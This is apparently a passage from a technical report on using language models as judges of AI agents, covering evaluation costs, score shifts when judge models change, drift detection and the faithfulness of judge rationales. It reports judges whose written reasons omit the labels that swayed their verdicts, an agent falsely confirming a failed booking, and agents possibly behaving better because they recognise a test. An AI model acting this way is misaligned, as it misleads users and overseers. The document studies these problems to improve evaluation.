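Most of the 510,000 tokens are repeats. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next call starts with the same text. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 prices per million tokens as $5 for ordinary input, $6.25 for storing text for five minutes, and $0.50 for rereading it.

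In the booking example, only 48,000 of the tokens in the judge's 15 calls are new, and the other 462,000 are repeats. The cost is for storing the new tokens once and rereading the repeated ones.

| Booking judge | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 20,000 | $0.10 |
| 15 calls without caching | 510,000 | $2.55 |
| 15 calls with caching | 48,000 stored, 462,000 reread | $0.53 |

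Caching cuts the cost of the loop by about four fifths, but the loop still costs five times as much as the single call. Measured costs are similar. The auditor in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* uses tools to look for faults in benchmark tasks, and typically rereads 100,000 to 600,000 cached tokens per task. It cost an average of $0.40 to $0.80 per task on six benchmarks, so auditing a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400.

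*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compares an agent with a direct call on a different job, matching classical texts to their translations. The agent's prompts totalled 75 million tokens, 85% of which were already in the cache. With caching, the agent cost $2.03, or 1.8 times as much as the direct call. Without caching, it would have cost about $8.30, or around seven times as much, assuming the direct call gained nothing from caching.

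The discount applies only if the start of the prompt is identical to the start of an earlier one. An evaluator that shortens its earlier notes may lose the discount. An evaluator that waits ten minutes for a test to finish may also lose it, unless it uses one-hour storage, which costs $10 per million tokens.

### Judging a long desktop run in one call

Wang and colleagues report token counts and total costs for OSWorld-Pro, where the judge reads a whole desktop run in one call. Their totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An average run has 144,566 input tokens, and Sol writes 12,004 output tokens per run at maximum reasoning effort, so judging a run costs $0.58 for input and $0.24 for output. The total for all 305 tasks is $249.60. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, writes more tokens, but its total is only $15.45 because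 its prices are much lower.

The abandoned design, with a separate call for every pairing of a step with a subgoal, would have cost far more. The paper gives no price for it, so the figures here are rough estimates. An average run has 55.1 steps and 9.2 subgoals, so matching steps to subgoals would alone take about 507 calls. In the final design, each step accounts for about 2,600 input tokens, mostly its screenshot. At one step per call, 507 calls would use about 1.33 million input tokens and cost about $5.30 per run with Sol, compared with $0.58 for the final design. Input for the whole set would cost about $1,600, and the follow-up questions on feasibility, progress and completion could raise that to about $2,150. The true figure is probably higher, because longer runs tend to have more subgoals and multiplying averages doesn't account for this.

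Their intermediate design made one call per step but sent each screenshot to the model only once, so identifying the subgoals this way would have used only slightly more tokens than the final design, which mainly saved time. If each call had also resent all the earlier screenshots, a run would have used about four million tokens, according to the formula. The number of tokens a multi-turn evaluator uses therefore depends more on how much each call repeats than on the number of calls.

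### More reasoning or a larger model

Lowering Sol's reasoning effort saves little because the input costs $176 at every setting. Turning reasoning off cuts the total cost by only a quarter and lowers the judge's accuracy on the final status of subgoals by ten percentage points.

| Judge and reasoning effort | Total cost | Step labels, average macro-F1 | Subgoals judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
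| Sol, maximum | $249.60 | 82.0 | 94.1% |
| Sol, medium | $198.52 | 80.1 | 92.9% |
| Sol, none | $188.99 | 74.8 | 83.8% |
| Terra, maximum | $155.04 | 80.9 | 93.9% |
| Terra, low | $97.74 | 75.6 | 89.1% |
| Luna, maximum | $15.45 | 75.7 | 91.2% |
| Luna, none | $9.53 | 71.0 | 84.3% |

Terra at maximum effort did slightly better than Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort on average across the step labels, for about a sixth of the price. Luna was much better than Terra at recognising when a step completed a subgoal (93.3 against 80.0) but worse at recognising progress (52.8 against 61.3), so the better choice depends on which label a team needs.

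More reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Luna judged 88.5% of subgoals correctly at low effort but 84.0% at high effort. Wang and colleagues ran each judge once, after early tests in which the average step score varied by at most 0.6 points between runs. Terra's 0.8-point lead over Sol at medium effort is barely larger than that variation, but the savings are clear.

### Why the tool-using judge in DevAI cost no more

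In the DevAI study by Zhuge and colleagues, the tool-using judge cost $30.58 and the single-turn judge cost $29.63, although the formula suggests that a tool-using judge should cost many times more.

The single-turn judge read everything, while the tool-using judge read only the relevant files and so started with a much smaller *T*. For example, if the first call uses 2,000 tokens and each later call uses 1,000 more than the one before, five calls use 20,000 tokens in total, the same as one call that reads a 20,000-token project. The airline could similarly give its judge a short summary of the booking run and let it look up individual steps.

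The tool-using judge took much longer, at 118 minutes compared with 11. In projects larger than DevAI's, selective reading could save more, but finding the right files could also take more calls.

The paper's best-known cost figure compares the tool-using judge with human raters. Three raters spent 86.5 hours on the evaluation, which Zhuge and colleagues priced at $15 an hour, or about $1,300 in total. The tool-using judge cost almost 98% less than that, but 3% more than the single-turn judge. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the saving as about 97% right after comparing the accuracy of the two judges, so a reader could easily mistake it for a saving over the single-turn judge.

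Even the comparison with people favours the judge, because the 86.5 hours include 28.5 hours of discussion to reach a consensus, and the judge's accuracy is closer to that of one rater working alone. One rater's share of the initial work was about 19 hours, or $290 at $15 an hour, so the judge cost roughly a tenth as much. That wage is very low for an AI expert, though, and a higher one would increase the saving.

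### Simulated customers and auditors

Running an interactive evaluator means paying for the simulated customer as well as the judge. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) report these costs for a shopping benchmark in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*. They tested eight agents in 160 conversations each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the customer and the main judge. The customer and judge together cost $94 per agent, or $0.59 per conversation.

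| Part of the system | Average tokens per conversation |
|---|---|
| Agent under test | 417,000 |
| Simulated customer | 257,000 |
| Judge | 90,000 |

The judge accounted for most of the $94 even though it used far fewer tokens than the customer. Its nine rubrics cost about $60, estimated by summing their median costs. The judge produced more than three times as much output as the customer, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Caching may also have reduced the cost of the customer's input, much of which repeated the conversation so far, but the paper doesn't report how much caching contributed.

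The two most expensive rubrics check for invented claims and inappropriate tool calls. Programs already do part of this work by comparing prices, stock levels and claimed actions with the store's records, and by accepting tool calls that exactly match the expected ones. Only the remaining questions go to the judge. An airline could check flight numbers and departure times the same way.

The $0.59 excludes the agents, which ran on the researchers' own hardware and used about 53 GPU-hours in total. A commercial agent can cost much more than its judge. In OSWorld-Pro, running the agent cost $0.51 per task with Luna and $9.56 with Sol, while judging a run with Sol cost $0.82. A team can judge stored runs again after changing its rubric, but it has to pay for new runs if it changes the simulated customer.

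A small pilot can underestimate these costs. The agents in the shopping benchmark used a median of about 146,000 tokens in a general shopping conversation, but some very long conversations raised the overall average to 417,000.

Published audit costs also vary widely. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4 took about 24 turns and $1 to audit each fine-tuned model. *AuditBench* (2026) ran a broader audit, using Petri's 106 default scenarios three times on each model. That made about 318 conversations per model, each up to 15 turns long, with a judge call after each conversation. The very long transcripts from the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $300 each to analyse.

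### Costs that token counts leave out

Restoring an environment takes computing time and engineering work. Shi and colleagues needed a separate cloud machine for each desktop run in AJ-Bench. They say tool-using judges cost substantially more than single-turn judges, but give no dollar figures.

Repeating evaluations also adds to the cost. Each judge in the main comparison evaluated the benchmark runs three times, but the margins of error on the small subsets were still wide. For example, DeepSeek's F1 with tools on text documents was 78.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.9 to 93.4. If its scores kept varying by the same amount, six repetitions instead of three would narrow this interval from about 30 points to 12 and double the cost. More repetitions would not remove the uncertainty from having only 24 text-document runs, since a new set of 24 might be easier or harder.

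Human labels can cost more than all the model calls. Labelling one OSWorld-Pro task took a person 5 to 20 hours. If a team wanted to check a new judge on 33 such tasks, which contain about 300 subgoals, the labels would cost between $2,500 and $9,900 at DevAI's rate of $15 an hour. Sol would judge the same tasks for $27. Labelling only the final status of each subgoal would be faster than labelling every step, and the team could reuse the labels for other judges.

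### Cost per correct verdict

To compare price and accuracy together, a team can divide the total cost by the number of correct verdicts:

```
cost per correct verdict = total cost / (number of verdicts × share correct)
```

At maximum effort, Sol judges 2,648 of OSWorld-Pro's 2,814 subgoals (94.1%) correctly. This costs $249.60 in total, or 9.4 cents per correct verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Cost per correct verdict | Cost of each additional correct verdict, compared with the row above |
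|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no reasoning | 2,372 | 0.4 cents | |
| Luna, maximum | 2,566 | 0.6 cents | 3 cents |
| Terra, maximum | 2,642 | 5.9 cents | $1.84 |
| Sol, maximum | 2,648 | 9.4 cents | about $16 |

The average cost is a poor way to compare judges because it favours cheap ones even when they make many mistakes. The agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals, so a program that always answered "completed" would judge those correctly and cost almost nothing.

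The last column is more useful. Switching from Luna to Terra costs $139.59 more and gives 76 more correct verdicts, or $1.84 for each. This is worth paying if a wrong verdict would cost the team more, for example because an engineer would spend half an hour looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Switching from Terra to Sol adds only six correct verdicts, which could easily be chance with one run per judge. A team could also have Luna judge everything and send only its doubtful verdicts to a more expensive judge.

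The tool-using judge in DevAI was much better value. With access to the trajectories, it agreed with the human consensus on about 90% of the requirements, compared with 70% for the single-turn judge. Zhuge and colleagues don't make clear whether their prices cover one agent's projects or all three, but the extra 95 cents bought at least 70 more correct verdicts, at less than two cents each. It also took 107 minutes longer, which would matter if an agent had to wait for the verdict but probably not if the evaluation ran overnight.

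## Whether scores survive a change of model

Suppose the airline's judge passes 70% of booking runs in March and 62% in September. The agent may have got worse, but the airline may also have switched to a newer judge over the summer. A new judge can score the same runs differently. This is called a version shift.

Scores can also become misleading even if the judge stays the same. People validate a judge against labelled runs from the agents available at the time, and its error rates may differ for later agents.

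### An old judge and a new agent

Take a judge that recognises 80% of successful runs and wrongly passes 10% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs, the judge reports 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 24%. If the next agent succeeds in 50%, the judge reports 45%. The true gain is 30 points, but the reported gain is only 21. A team that knows both error rates can correct for this:

```
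true success rate = (reported rate − false pass rate) / (recall − false pass rate)
```

For the second agent, this gives (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 50%.

The correction fails if the new agent's mistakes are less obvious. If the judge wrongly passes 30% of the new agent's failures, it reports 55%, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 64%.

Judges' error rates differ between agents. In the web-agent study by Lù and colleagues, the same judge overstated some agents' success rates much more than others'. PRDJudge, the trained judge of Python projects, did well on agents that were absent from its training data, but it had tests that people had checked in advance. To find out whether a judge still works on a new agent, a team has to label some of that agent's runs, because old labelled runs contain none of the new agent's mistakes.

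### Three ways a new judge can differ

When the judge changes, the usual worry is that the new one is stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that strictness is only one of three things that can change. They describe version *v* of a judge as a function:

```
s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)
```

Here *x* is the item being judged, and *z(x)* lists its quality on each criterion, such as correctness and politeness. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, and *b* sets how generous the judge is overall. The function *g* turns the result into a score, always giving better results higher scores. The table shows how a change in each part might affect five booking runs when the pass mark is 7.

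| Judge | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | D, E |
| New judge, moved origin (*b*) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | C, D, E |
| New judge, changed order (*w*) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | B, D |
| New judge, lost resolution (*g*) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | All |

A constant shift in scores is easy to correct. Raising the pass mark to 8 restores the old result, and a team can work out the adjustment from a few runs scored by both judges.

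If the order has changed, no pass mark selects D and E without B, so the team has to rescore its old runs with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge's scores no longer distinguish the runs, the team shouldn't use that judge.

### What happened in three replacements

Zhang and Yang tested this on 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which reviewers had already identified the flaws. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and compared three pairs of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. Forty-eight of the proposals formed an anchor set, a frozen set of cases that a team scores again whenever the judge changes. It included 12 clean proposals and 12 flawed ones. The rest formed the pool, which they used to check whether results from the anchors hold more widely.

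The shifts in the table are measured in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, on the same scale.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old to new | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
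| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Two of the three new judges were more lenient, so newer judges aren't always stricter. It is unclear whether Gemma was stricter or more lenient, because the 95% confidence interval for the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter.

Gemma's average score shifted little between versions, but its scores for the weakest and strongest proposals changed much more. The new version scored the proposals that reviewers rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and those they rated highest 0.43 higher. Zhang and Yang class this as a changed order. It may well be an improvement, since the new version is also much better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones. But scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even after adding a constant.

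Zhang and Yang class the change in Qwen's scores as mainly a uniform shift, which is a little generous. Some of the top 30% would have changed even without a new version, because a judge doesn't give identical scores twice. Replacing the old version added 12 percentage points to this turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. For all three pairs, the old and new versions' rankings also agreed less with each other than two rankings from the same version did. A straight-line conversion from old to new scores could correct most of Qwen's average shift, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

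The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, yet its explanations were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without scoring, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. The new version could therefore find flaws, but its scores no longer reflected them. Reading a few of its explanations would probably not have revealed the problem.

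Changing the sampling temperature didn't help. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model's scores didn't collapse on 48 pieces of code review. Whether a judge works can therefore depend on the prompt and the subject, so a team has to test it on its own material.

Scores could also shift because the two versions know different things. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This barely reduced the gap, and irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. But the facts about the proposals covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so they may have been the wrong ones. A judge that uses tools to read the decisive database row might behave differently.

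### A test before the new judge takes over

Zhang and Yang propose scoring the anchors with both versions, which takes about 200 calls, and then asking three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree on the ranking less than either agrees with itself | Rescore old cases or keep the old judge |
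| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of cases change sides at the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

Resolution comes first because a judge that gives everything a 7 can't be calibrated, however small its average shift.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so the test result was to calibrate. On the pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of proposals crossed the pass mark, which calibration reduced to 19%. The test therefore identified the type of change but underestimated its size, whereas for Gemma the anchors had overestimated it. The result was also to calibrate for the other pair, a small and a large DeepSeek model. Neither pair tested whether the method can detect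 a changed order or lost resolution in a new case.

The first threshold also needs changing for judges that label runs only as pass or fail, because one of the two labels always makes up at least half the verdicts. The airline could use balanced accuracy on its labelled anchors instead.

### Essay scores and pairwise choices

Larger shifts appear in essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam scored from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

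| Replacement | Change in average score | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that new versions would change the average score but leave agreement within 0.02 of its old value. No pair passed that test. Failing it doesn't prove that agreement changed. The Llama result is inconclusive, but the intervals for the change in agreement exclude zero for the other four pairs.

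Ordinary correlation does not change when every score moves by the same amount, so it would not have revealed the largest shift. Sonnet 4.6 correlated slightly better with human scores than Sonnet 4.5 did (0.53 against 0.51), even though the average score it gave was 133 points lower. A school that switched to the new judge between years and compared the averages could wrongly conclude that its students' writing had become much worse.

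Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the false decline, but individual verdicts were still unreliable. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite human scores high enough to pass. Calibration cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%.

Detecting a shift takes fewer essays. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli used models hosted on one commercial platform, so a change in the platform's software could explain part of any shift. The platform also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

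In a study by Yang and colleagues, changing the model had less effect on judges that choose between two answers. They tested four successive releases of MiniMax, and none of the nine comparisons between adjacent releases showed a significant change in accuracy. The largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, and only on two of the four datasets.

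These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's. A judge that becomes equally harsher on both answers still picks the same winner, so pairwise choices can stay the same when scores shift. But two judges that are each right 80% of the time could still disagree on up to 40% of the pairs if they made their mistakes on different ones. A team that replaces its judge should therefore compare accuracy and also count the verdicts that change.

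### Whether the agent or the judge has changed

A company that uses a hosted judge may not know that the judge has changed. When scores fall, it has to decide whether to repair the agent or recalibrate the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these cases by mixing human-labelled anchors into the stream of new cases. The anchors never change, so a worse agent can't affect their scores, and if those scores shift, the judge has changed.

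It is hard to tell when a difference in scores is more than chance. A common method retests the latest scores after every new one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the stream. In Li's main experiment, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. For scores between 0 and 1, each anchor updates the bettor's wealth:

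```
g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2
new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(g₀ − g))
```

Here *g* is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, and *g₀* is its average under the original judge. The stake *λ* depends only on earlier anchors. This bet wins when the judge becomes stricter, and a second bet with the sign reversed wins when it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each bet breaks even on average and has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying its starting wealth by 100. Li scores five qualities in each answer and makes two bets on each quality, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the company checks.

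Suppose *g₀* is 0.50 and the airline's new judge scores every anchor 0.20 lower. Then *g* falls to 0.40, and with a stake of 1, each anchor raises the wealth by 10%. The wealth passes 100 times its starting value after 49 anchors. If the airline scores one anchor for every five customer conversations, the alarm comes after about 245 conversations. Real scores vary more, so the delay would vary too.

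A separate monitor tracks the scores of new cases and raises an alarm when they fall. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of cases after the new-case alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new cases and can set off the new-case alarm first.

Li tested the method by telling a judge to mark more strictly. With 200 anchors, one scored for every five new cases, and a waiting period of 300 cases, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 simulated streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. With too few anchors, it can wrongly identify the system as the cause. It did so in 98 of 120 streams in another test on chatbot answers, which used 50 anchors, one scored for every 20 cases, and a shorter waiting period.

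The method also detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed this switch to the system, but that result partly follows from the method's design, because the monitor reacts only to falling scores.

If the agent and the judge change at the same time, the method is designed to attribute a change in scores to the judge. The airline should therefore check its agent again after repairing the judge. Anchors also can't show whether an unchanged judge scores a new agent accurately, so checking that still requires new labels.

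### Judges that inspect agent runs

All the studies of version shift described above use texts such as proposals, essays, chatbot answers and summaries, and none uses agent runs. A long run gives two judges more opportunities to notice different things, while a clear database result might make them agree more. The shifts may therefore differ in size for agent runs.

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. Each of its 842 tasks is based on a skill, a written procedure for work such as checking citations. The judge, GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, inspects the evaluated agent's trajectory and the files it left behind, and decides separately whether the run meets each criterion.

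The judge made 941 such decisions twice on 50 tasks attempted by Claude Opus 4.8. The two sets disagreed on 3.3% of decisions (kappa 0.91), and each disagreed with human labels about as often (kappa 0.90 or 0.91). Agreement with human labels is stronger evidence than consistency alone, but the human check covered only one of the eight agents in the benchmark, so the judge's error rates on the others are unknown.

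The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5.5, running inside Claude Code, judge three agents' runs on the same tasks. The table gives the results for runs in which the agents could read the skill.

| Agent | Completion criteria met, GPT-5.5 judge | Completion criteria met, Sonnet 5.5 judge | Tasks with every criterion met, GPT-5.5 judge | Tasks with every criterion met, Sonnet 5.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
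| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 73.4% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 66.2% | 20% | 8% |

The agents ranked in the same order under both judges, on this score and on the benchmark's others. Li, Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that their rubrics are robust. But the order is less secure than it looks, because Opus led GLM by ten points under the first judge and by only two under the second, which is a single task out of 50.

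The strict scores fell so far because one rejected criterion fails the whole task, so a modest difference between judges can become a large difference in scores. If every task had eight criteria and the new judge independently rejected about 7% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted, that alone would lower Opus's score from 52% to 30%. People gave Opus 54% on the same tasks, so Sonnet 5.5 was probably too harsh. But the comparison changed both the model and the program that runs it, so either could have caused the drop. In AJ-Bench, changing the program alone had a large effect on some scores.

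### New simulated customers

An interactive evaluator also includes a simulated user, and changing the model that plays it can change an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept a GPT-4o agent fixed and changed only the simulated customer on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with its successor, Sonnet 4.5. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer model was a better customer or had seen the public benchmark during training.

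A newer model can also be worse at simulating the customer. In the experiment by Jain and Sandhu, GPT-5.4 mini broke its instructions more often than GPT-4.1 mini, and the agent succeeded less often when GPT-5.4 mini was the simulator. The effect of changing the simulator also depended on the domain. Across seven simulators, the same agent's success rate ranged from 59% to 89% on retail tasks but only from 41% to 46% on banking tasks. Neither study shows whether a new simulator would change the ranking of agents, since each tested only one agent.

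Some benchmarks seem less sensitive to which model simulates the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent's two completion scores varied little across simulated users, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points. But the first score was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5, a difference that could matter when comparing agents with similar scores.

A simulator's own quality score may not reveal these problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replayed real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps, using a simulated user. The researchers introduced ten faults, one at a time, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work or to favour one agent over the others. They kept the original session and the agent the same. Three existing sets of quality measures detected only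 five or six of the faults, and all three missed the favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. The researchers then designed their own measures to address these gaps. Those measures detected all ten faults, but a test with new faults would be more convincing.

Simulators may keep their relative strengths when the agent changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulators with real people and found that the most and least human-like simulators stayed largely in the same order with a different agent. A team might therefore not have to repeat its choice of simulator for every new agent, though it should still check that the scores are right.

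### Changing one part at a time

To find out which part caused a change in scores, a team should start by having the old and new judges score the same saved transcripts. Any difference beyond the judges' normal variation then comes from the change of judge. If the judge uses tools, both judges also need the same saved database or web pages. Otherwise a changed fare on a live page could look like a difference between judges.

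Saved transcripts can't show the effect of a new simulated customer, because the agent would have responded differently to different messages. The team has to run new conversations, keeping the agent, tools and starting database the same. It should also repeat the test with the old customer, to see how much results vary by chance. Both judges can then score every conversation. Suppose the airline gets these success rates:

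| Conversations | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Saved, old customer | 60% | 52% |
| New, old customer | 61% | 53% |
| New, new customer | 70% | 66% |

The new judge lowers the score by eight points on conversations with the old customer, and the new customer raises it by nine points under the old judge. A team that tested each change separately and added the effects would expect the score to rise from 61% to 62%, but making both changes raises it to 66%. The new judge lowers the score by only four points on conversations with the new customer, perhaps because that customer states its requests more clearly.

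With 400 conversations in each row, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point customer effect runs from about 2 to 16 points. The effect of the judge is usually easier to measure because both judges score the same conversations. The airline should test at least two agents, since a new customer might help one much more than the other and change which ranks higher.

The same approach works for changes to the tools, the database or the program that runs the judge. The new conversations matter even more for an auditor. A more skilful auditor may find more deception in an unchanged agent, and a newer agent may behave better partly because it recognises the test. Scoring old audit transcripts with a new judge would reveal neither effect.

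### Keeping an old judge or adopting a better one

A team can avoid version shifts by pinning its judge, which means keeping the same model files and settings. This is easiest with open weights, because no provider can alter or withdraw a copy the team has saved. A dated version of a hosted model offers less protection, since the provider can still retire it or change the software around it.

Pinning the judge model would have protected a team from Mistral's collapse, but the team would also have missed the better separation of the new Qwen and Gemma versions. An old judge may also miss more and more of the mistakes newer agents make. A pinned judge is probably better for tracking small changes in one agent over a few months. For safety checks, catching new kinds of harm usually matters more than keeping scores comparable, so switching to a stronger judge is worth the disruption.

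A team can use both judges for a while and then rescore its stored runs with the new one, so that every point on the trend comes from the same judge. Rescoring is often affordable. At $0.82 per run, the cost of OSWorld-Pro's most expensive judge, rescoring 1,000 runs would cost $820. Rescoring also works when the two judges order results differently, which calibration can't correct. But it requires the full transcripts and, for a tool-using judge, a copy of the environment as each agent left it, so the team has to save these in advance.

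## How far a verdict can be explained and checked

A team that saves its transcripts can score a run again with a new judge. If the two judges disagree, or a customer disputes the result, someone has to work out which verdict is right. How hard that is depends on the record each judge produced.

### Four kinds of record

In the booking run, the change tool returned "OK", the change then failed, and the agent told the customer that she was flying on Thursday. A judge that correctly marks this run as a failure could leave up to four records.

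| Record | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Task completion: fail | Whether another judge agrees |
| Rationale | "The agent confirmed a Thursday flight, but the change never took effect." | Whether the reason is plausible |
| Cited steps | Step 12: the tool returned "OK". Step 13: the agent confirmed Thursday. No later step looks up the booking. | Whether those steps match the description |
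| Log of checks | A query on the saved database returned one booking, for Tuesday. Another returned "failed" for the change request. | Whether the same queries return the same rows |

A program can partly check a judge's citations by confirming that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) keeps each step's original identifier so that a program can match the judge's citations to errors that people have marked.

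The steps the judge cites show only that the agent never confirmed the change. The log of the judge's checks shows that the change failed, and anyone with the saved database can repeat the query. The program that runs the tools has to write this log, because a description the judge gives from memory is just another rationale.

Between reading the record and giving a verdict, some evaluators also produce evidence that a reader can inspect. You et al. describe GEMA-Score, which extracts clinical terms that the later scoring must cite, and MATH-VF, which rewrites informal mathematical reasoning as formal statements for other models and tools to verify one by one.

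### Whether a rationale gives the real grounds

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) criticises earlier studies of judges' explanations for testing only whether the explanations were coherent or stable, or for not testing them at all. Researchers can test whether a rationale gives the real reason for a verdict by changing an irrelevant detail, seeing whether the verdict changes, and checking whether the rationale mentions that detail. Tests of agents' own reasoning use the same method.

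Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six judge models. Each judge chose between two answers to a factual question or two short stories, and gave a brief reason. The researchers added made-up labels, for example dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped them. They used 100 pairs of answers and 100 pairs of stories. The table gives some of the results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

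| Judge and texts | Label | Shift (percentage points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

GPT-4o changed its choice on at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs, and none of its 200 rationales mentioned the dates. The figure of 30 is a minimum because changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure.

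The last row shows the opposite problem, where Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity but the label hardly affected its choices. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, after finding that judges sometimes mentioned an answer's citations but still declared a tie. Searching rationales for suspicious words can therefore miss cues that affected the verdict and flag cues that had little or no effect.

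The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study are old, and they were asked for a brief reason, which left little room to mention a label. Newer judges that write longer rationales might mention it more often. But brevity alone probably doesn't explain why the study's judges never mentioned the label despite a shift of 30 or 71 points.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined whether labels influence judges' explanations. Five small judges, with seven to nine billion parameters, compared two summaries with the same content, both written by the same language model. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarising software. The right answer was a tie, whatever the labels.

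The judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped, and the researchers then revealed the original labels. With a plain prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. With a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, they changed between 5% and 22%. Under this protocol, the judge writes notes with quotations for each criterion, cannot change them afterwards, and scores from them alone. Part of the improvement may come from ties, because a judge with no preference has less to revise. Without labels, judges using this protocol declared a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs, while judges using the plain prompt declared almost none.

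The study is better evidence that labels change verdicts than that explanations change to fit the labels. When the verdict stayed the same under misleading labels, the reported difference between the old and new explanations was 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical. Unrelated texts would score about 0.5 under the paper's formula, so the reported figures would mean that two explanations of the same verdict were less alike than unrelated texts. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed.

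### What a log of checks adds

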